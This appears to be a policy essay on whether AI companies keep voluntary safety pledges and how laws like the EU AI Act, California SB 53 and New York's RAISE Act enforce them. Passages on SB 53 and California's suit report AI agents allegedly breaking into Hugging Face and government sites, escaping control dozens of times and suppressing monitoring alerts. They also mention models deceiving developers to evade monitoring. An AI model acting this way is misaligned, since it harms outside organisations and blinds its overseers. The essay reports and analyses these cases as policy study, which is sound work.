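In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find faults, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

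Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. They searched for documents the companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point where one showed that the company had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

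The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The companies did particularly badly on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The average is 23% in the paper's detailed results, because the data company Palantir has full marks there but none in the summary.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

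The companies did best on marking AI-generated images and sound, with an average score of 92%, but half of them got full points automatically because they made no models that generate images or sound. Without those automatic points, the average across all the commitments would be about 50%.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly. A company might guard its weights well and sensibly not describe how, or it might lack permission to disclose what it told a government or a rival.

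The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for steps towards a commitment even when it also did things that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum that could share information, but only seven got the point for belonging to one that demonstrably shared information about risks.

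Even a perfect measure of compliance wouldn't show that the pledge caused it. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, after they had signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. The researchers think the first group scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which companies would advertise anyway. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* also found it unclear whether companies had done the work because of the pledge. A better study would score signatories and similar non-signatories both before and after the signing.

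In November 2024, after Donald Trump's election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to the commitments. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Nobody formally cancelled the commitments, but government officials were unlikely to ask about them.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, a promise much easier to check than one about "protecting children".

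METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Ten were original signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined after the summit.

| When the framework appeared | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Before they signed | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (May 2024) |
| Summer 2024 | Naver |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft; xAI, as a draft |
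| Not on METR's list in March 2025 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

Six of the seven companies that published frameworks after signing did so in the month of the deadline. This is better evidence that a pledge changed behaviour than anything in the White House scores, because so many companies are unlikely to have finished at that moment for other reasons. But the pledge may only have led them to publish earlier than they otherwise would have. New laws were also coming, and a company that expected to need a framework had little reason to wait.

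Some of the missing companies matter more than others. Inflection was no longer much of a frontier developer when it signed, because Microsoft had already hired most of its staff. Mistral is a more serious case, since reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were still urging it to publish a full framework in July 2026, more than two years after Seoul.

xAI met the deadline only on paper. Its draft covered unspecified future models that it was not yet developing, and it promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date in May 2025 and published the revision in August. The reviewers' complaint that its thresholds lead to no decision also shows how little the Seoul deadline could secure. Anyone can check that a framework exists, but the promise to publish one doesn't make it good. In its statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the companies' plans and said that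 governments needed to enforce the transparency of those plans.

### Promises to pause

The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. They made no exception for what competitors might do, but each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

By 2025, companies had begun adding exceptions to their safety commitments that depended on what other developers did. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

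Anthropic made the most discussed change to a public pledge. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, the 2023 framework that other companies copied, committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

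Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company alone might be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards. It replaced the old promise with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

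Critics doubted that the replacement would do the same job. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had seen a draft, told *Time* he thought the change showed that methods for assessing risk were failing to keep up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused all four companies that had weakened their pause promises of "moving the goalposts". They thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

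Anthropic's main argument, that it could lose ground to less careful rivals, is serious. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and outsiders valued the promise because it seemed to bind the company even when a rival might benefit. The cost of keeping the promise had also grown enormously with Anthropic's revenue, and anyone predicting whether it would last should have given that cost more weight than the company's sincerity.

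The new condition is hard to check because Anthropic itself decides whether it has a "significant lead", and outsiders can't easily tell whether it does. If every developer thinks it is behind or only slightly ahead, no one has to pause. But the 2026 policy is easier to check than the old one in one way, because outsiders can see whether a risk report appears and criticise its contents. They could have tested the 2023 promise only if Anthropic had admitted to falling short of its own safeguards.

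A promise to pause that depends on rivals can still be useful if the companies also arrange to pause together. In September 2026, Amodei called for limits of that kind as one step in a plan that began with a promise Anthropic could keep on its own.

### Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that voluntary standards would work better if permanent evaluators could verify compliance.

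Altman matched the promise the same day. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed the call to pace AI. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In an open letter six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum also welcomed posts by Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

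These endorsements required no action, and the term "employee-like" left much to negotiate. The letter's minimum conditions partly clarified it. Besides the demands on access, publication and retaliation, the signatories asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer and disclose the terms of their access. They also wanted embedded evaluation to add to public transparency, not replace it.

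Negotiations were difficult at first. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

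Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, desks and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the main terms of the arrangement. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

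The embedded team is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with other companies could leak the architecture, though it says it generally tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

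The exclusion of architecture is the most likely to cause trouble, because an evaluator could need to know a model's architecture to judge whether people will be able to read its reasoning. An evaluator who has to ask for this information is in a weaker position than a senior employee who already has it.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has three tiers:

- In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
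- In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly.
- In the highest, they have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported in September that embedded specialists would get access "comparable to an employee's", and that the two companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. In October Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so it seems to fail the letter's condition about other commercial business.

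Anthropic had a working arrangement with METR 33 days after the essay, on terms close to what Amodei promised. But Anthropic chose its own evaluators, and the public knows the terms mainly from Anthropic's account. METR's first critical report will be a better test of the pledge, particularly if Anthropic asks for redactions that METR thinks are unjustified.

### OpenAI's version of the promise

OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are harder to reconcile with Altman's promise. The table compares them with the letter and with Anthropic's terms for METR.

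| Subject | AI Evaluator Forum's minimum | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal systems | The same access as highly privileged employees | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exclusions | Selected models, data and records for each project; no internal Slack |
| Conversations with staff | Candid and one-to-one | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo may speak freely only with pre-approved staff |
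| Publication | Time-limited redactions for specific reasons | No veto; METR can criticise redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Checking whether the company keeps its commitments | Included, as part of assessing its practices | METR can publish on practices and incidents | Not part of any of the four assessments |

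According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was less extensive than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Thezvi also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had fired that autumn, wrote on X that Altman's promise now looked like "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for important safety claims.

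Both descriptions can be true, because an assessor can have deep access to one training run and still be unable to notice a problem elsewhere in the company. A narrow assignment also makes sense for a pilot, since neither side yet knows how to handle confidential material or disagreements over findings. But it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing a date for keeping that promise, or by saying openly that it no longer intends to keep it.

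Altman's pledge has nevertheless done some good, because critics could compare the November terms with it point by point and OpenAI had to explain the differences. The other chief executives who praised the idea were vaguer, and their companies do not appear to have announced comparable arrangements by early December. If so, they have escaped most of the criticism OpenAI received.

### What makes a pledge checkable

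Critics can avoid some of these disputes by asking for better wording at the start. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are precise, fit each company's role, and let the public verify them. Together with the later cases, their advice suggests five features to ask for:

- The company promises a specific act by a specific date. Anyone with a calendar could see that xAI had missed its three-month deadline, whereas people can argue for years over whether a company has "empowered" its safety team.
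- The promise fits the company. The 2023 signatories included businesses that mostly didn't develop models, so a promise to guard model weights meant little coming from them.
- The company publishes both the text and the evidence that it has complied. Wang and colleagues suggest a report six months after signing, and they praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its commitments alongside what it has done about each. By contrast, as Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August, the government reviewed a framework for testing models with several developers and refused to release it. Outsiders can't check a company against terms they haven't seen.
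- Someone outside the company can observe a breach. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* gives the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed them underground. Outsiders can't see how fast a company's AI is improving its successors, so a promise to limit the pace needs an evaluator inside the company who can publish what they find.
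- The company states when it may abandon the promise, who decides, and how it will announce the decision. A promise that depends on competitors should name the competitors and the evidence that would count.

A checkable pledge may still be weak, since a company can easily promise to publish a one-page framework by a set date. Companies may also promise less when they know outsiders will check. For a new practice such as embedded evaluation, a modest pledge with a date and a published result is probably more useful than an ambitious one that each side can interpret as it likes.

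### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary and two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It must also ensure that they don't hack into other systems.
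2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The design is sensible because each layer checks the one before it. The third layer also goes beyond the 2023 commitments, which included outside testing of models but no outside check on a company's own controls. Meta and xAI signed, although both had been slower than Anthropic and OpenAI to accept outside scrutiny.

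The accord's third layer, as quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, commits companies to "partner with" an auditor but doesn't specify how much the auditor may see or publish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and talked of naming about ten people to oversee it. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they pledged. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that companies would police themselves well enough, given the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard thought only legal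 liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

The accord gained some dates on 3 December, when officials met representatives of the six companies. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, they set these milestones:

| Date | What the companies said they would do | What outsiders could check |
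|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Whether the company names the auditor and publishes the terms |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and stop them from accessing systems unexpectedly | The announcement, but not whether the controls work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes the standards |
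| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the meeting took place, if the company says so |

The dates are an improvement, but these milestones don't require companies to publish what the auditors or board committees find. The first milestone is also much harder for some companies to meet than for others. Anthropic and OpenAI could plausibly point to evaluators they already work with. A company with no evaluator has less than a month to find an auditor, agree on access and sign a contract, so it may well hire a firm that asks few questions.

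Journalists could make the milestones more demanding without any change to the accord. On 1 January they could ask all six companies who their auditor is, what the auditor can't see, whether it can speak to staff alone, and whether it can publish without permission. On 1 February they could ask whether the board committee has met and whether the auditor spoke to it directly. They could print the answers side by side, with a blank for any company that doesn't reply, which would take one reporter a few days.

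## Laws that bind companies that will not volunteer

Companies can decline to join the White House accord, and those that signed it risk no fine for breaking it. Law can change this in three ways. Before a bill passes, companies may adopt a norm voluntarily so that legislators see no need for the bill. If the bill passes, it can impose the norm on companies that would never have volunteered. Older laws against deception may also let a court hold companies to what they have already told the public.

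### The threat of a law

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proposed law would cost each of ten developers $100 million and has a 60% chance of passing. If all ten adopted a weaker voluntary version for $10 million each, the chance would fall to 30%. Each would then spend $10 million to save an expected $30 million. But if one developer's adoption lowers the chance by only three percentage points, a developer acting alone would spend $10 million to save an expected $3 million, so it waits for the others. The threat of a law should therefore work best when a government or an industry body gets the companies to move together.

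John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found some support for the general argument in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). They used membership of environmental groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to such groups. Those members may also have put pressure on companies directly, so the threat may not explain the whole effect.

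A company can avoid a law by appearing to have solved the problem, so what matters is whether it follows through. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* notes that some self-regulation seems to be mere public relations, aimed at reducing criticism or the threat of government rules.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some sites had committed to policing their own compliance. They were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

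*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, by Toffel and Short, found a similar divide. On average, sites that committed to self-policing later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. Both effects were clear at sites with clean records, but the study found no evidence of either at sites with worse records.

A government that tells a company to sign a pledge or face penalties may therefore get a signature but little change in the company's behaviour. This could be because threats make people resentful, or because the companies that sign only under threat were always the least willing. Regular inspection seems more useful, although it also carries an implied threat. In an article on the 2010 study, Ruvinsky quotes Short's suggestion that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs".

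The parallel with AI is imperfect because the industrial sites had promised to check their compliance with a law that already bound them. No comparable law backed AI companies' safety pledges until 2025. The threat of an American law has also been hard to believe at times. In 2025 Congress considered but did not pass a ten-year ban on most state AI laws. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump signed an order that year aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation.

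### Clinical trial results

Medical journals could make researchers register trials but couldn't make them publish the results. A 2007 American law tried to do that by requiring the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day under the law. Detailed rules took effect in January 2017.

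In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Organisations that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few, perhaps because they had staff dedicated to meeting such deadlines.

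The FDA had not levied any fines. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than four years after the rules took effect.

The law may still have done some good. Nobody knows how many of the 64% would have appeared without it, and a legal duty gives a conscientious researcher an argument to use with a busy employer. But sponsors that wanted to keep disappointing results quiet could see that others had done so without penalty. DeVito and colleagues blamed the lack of enforcement and suggested that public audits naming each sponsor might help in the meantime. They could run such an audit because the law set a deadline and the results were either on the website or missing. Outsiders would have found it much harder to check compliance with a vaguer duty.

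### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

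The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the law. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that it may take their commitments into account when it sets fines. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the law. It has to show that its own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the code point by point, and it can expect more requests for information. Refusing to sign therefore means more work for its staff and less legal certainty.

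Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. If Meta is right, it can meet the Act's requirements in its own way, and the Commission will have to judge whether it has.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It might seem odd that the company with one of the worst grades for safety accepted the safety chapter, but this fits its behaviour elsewhere. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a separate California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Training data appears to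 be the secret it most wants to keep, and the EU requires a public summary of that data whether or not a company signs.

Signing doesn't guarantee much openness towards the public either. Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the Commission, but have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. A year after Mistral signed the code, reviewers were still asking it to publish a full framework. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored only slightly higher than non-signatories on their transparency index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Companies willing to sign may have been more open anyway.

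Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. It is too early to tell whether the Commission will use these powers more readily than the FDA used its own.

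### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill, because he considered it too burdensome for developers. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) reports that the bill's author returned with a narrower one, SB 53, which drew on the advice of a panel the governor had convened. Legislators then softened SB 53 further. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that companies use internally.

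The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to:

- publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and the risks of internal use, and comply with it;
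- publish any significant change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

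Companies can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar to California's SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. This could make a large difference, because SB 53 only requires developers to describe their approach to outside assessment and report how far outsiders were involved. A company could truthfully answer that no outsiders were involved.

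| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

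The EU could fine a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion, while California could fine it at most about $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company could plausibly argue it had no duty to report the attack.

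OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it said the law should require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security. It had opposed California's earlier bill in 2024. OpenAI made the request after the attack, when it was already tightening its own monitoring, so it would have been asking rivals to take on work it had already accepted. A conditional cooperator would do this, although it would also suit a company trying to improve its reputation.

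Meta and xAI are large enough for these laws to cover them, but DeepSeek and Mistral may escape California's main duties. DeepSeek trained its best-known models with unusually little computing power, and Mistral may have had too little revenue. Lowering the computing and revenue thresholds would cover more companies, but it would also strengthen the complaint that safety rules protect incumbents.

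### Promises that become enforceable

SB 53 makes a company's own framework legally binding. In February 2026 a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk "high". The Midas Project said that under the company's framework this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, which OpenAI did not seem to have put in place.

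OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this ability. The attorney general's office, the only body that can seek the penalties, would not say whether it was investigating.

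The Midas Project could make its accusation only because the framework was public and fairly specific. A company that faces a fine for breaking its framework has a reason to write a vague one, which would protect it from critics as well as from the state. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the safeguards. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring companies to state, for each threshold, what they will do and who decides.

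Deception law covers even statements that companies made before any AI law existed. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a business whose statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the business meant to deceive. States have similar laws. The FTC has used this power since the late 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which most had no general legal duty to publish. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 by accepting an order about its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating that order.

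Safety claims could work in the same way. A developer that says it monitors every test when it doesn't is making a false statement. A promise to admit evaluators next year is harder to challenge, because a company can make it sincerely and later change its mind. Regulators would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers, many of whom have never heard of a safety framework. Deception law can't replace a duty to disclose, because companies that have promised nothing have the least to fear from it.

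### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

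IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two claims, the first of which uses California's Unfair Competition Law. This law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the attorney general's office says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. Because that assurance was about existing practice, it is much easier to challenge under deception law than a promise about the future.

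The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the damage unsafe tests could cause to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs their benefit to society. This claim seems harder to prove because much of that harm has not happened.

California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. However, IBTimes UK notes that these were losses of control reported by OpenAI, not confirmed cyberattacks. In one of the more serious incidents in the complaint, OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

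California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI denies stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

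No court has ruled on either claim. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person misled as a separate violation.

Court orders and the evidence a case uncovers could matter more than the fines. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of AI agents, and that the documents exchanged before trial could give a fuller account of what happened. A settlement might keep that account private.

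Other states have brought deception claims over a different danger. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The state accuses them of hiding ChatGPT's risks and ignoring warnings from inside and outside the company (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November, at least eight states had sued over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

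California's case could also discourage openness. The complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that OpenAI gave the state its evidence. The state could reply that OpenAI got into trouble partly by disclosing too little, since the public knew of fewer incidents than the company had admitted privately. Legislators could protect candour by adopting aviation's rule that regulators can't use a prompt report against the person who filed it. Regulators could still punish misconduct they discovered in other ways. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records but doesn't stop regulators from using them against whoever filed them.

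### Does compulsion displace willingness?

Some people worry that once a norm becomes law, companies will do only what the law requires. The usual evidence is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents ten shekels, about $3, for collecting a child at least ten minutes late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled at those centres, with no similar rise at the other four. When the six centres dropped the fine in week 17, parents kept coming late at the higher rate.

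The likely explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. The fine may also have shown them that nothing worse would happen if they were late. An AI company could treat a small penalty the same way, and $1 million is very small for a large developer. Short and Toffel's finding that companies follow through better without explicit threats also suggests compulsion can make companies less willing to comply.

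But the experiment tested only a small fine. A fine of 1,000 shekels would presumably have brought most parents back on time. Parents were also dealing with teachers they knew, whereas a company's managers answer to investors and may feel little guilt towards a regulator. And many of the companies at issue weren't volunteering, so a fine couldn't make them stop. Short and Toffel themselves concluded that self-regulation can't replace traditional deterrence.

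The objection is strongest for companies that already do more than the law requires. If the law requires them to publish a summary, lawyers at Anthropic or OpenAI might ask why the company should publish anything else. SB 53 encourages developers to exceed its minimum but doesn't reward them for doing so. Parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the fine was removed, which is also a reason to worry about repeal. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, companies might not return to disclosing as much as they did before the laws.

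Lawmakers can make it harder for developers to treat penalties as a business expense by raising them for repeated violations, as New York does, and by letting a regulator stop the conduct. If the European Commission withdraws a model from the market, the developer can't pay a fine to keep selling it.

### Paperwork

Disclosure duties can also produce documents that nobody uses. A company could satisfy much of SB 53 with a long, careful framework that changes no decision, and writing it might take safety staff away from testing models. The extra work should be modest for companies that already publish system cards, because SB 53 accepts a system card as the required report if it contains the necessary information. Companies that don't yet publish them will have more to do, particularly if requirements differ slightly from state to state.

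Mandatory disclosure can change conduct when it is specific. A federal rule from the late 1990s made larger water suppliers mail their customers a yearly report on water quality. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that this requirement cut the larger suppliers' violations of drinking-water standards by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

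The water reports gave measured levels of named contaminants beside the legal limits, so a customer could see a failure at a glance. AI has few agreed measures of danger and hardly any legal limits, and a company's description of its "approach" to risk is much harder to judge. Lawmakers could get closer to the water rule by requiring a one-page table with every release. It would list each dangerous capability the developer tested for, its threshold, the result, who ran the test, and who approved the release. Regulators could check for missing rows in minutes and spend their time verifying the answers.
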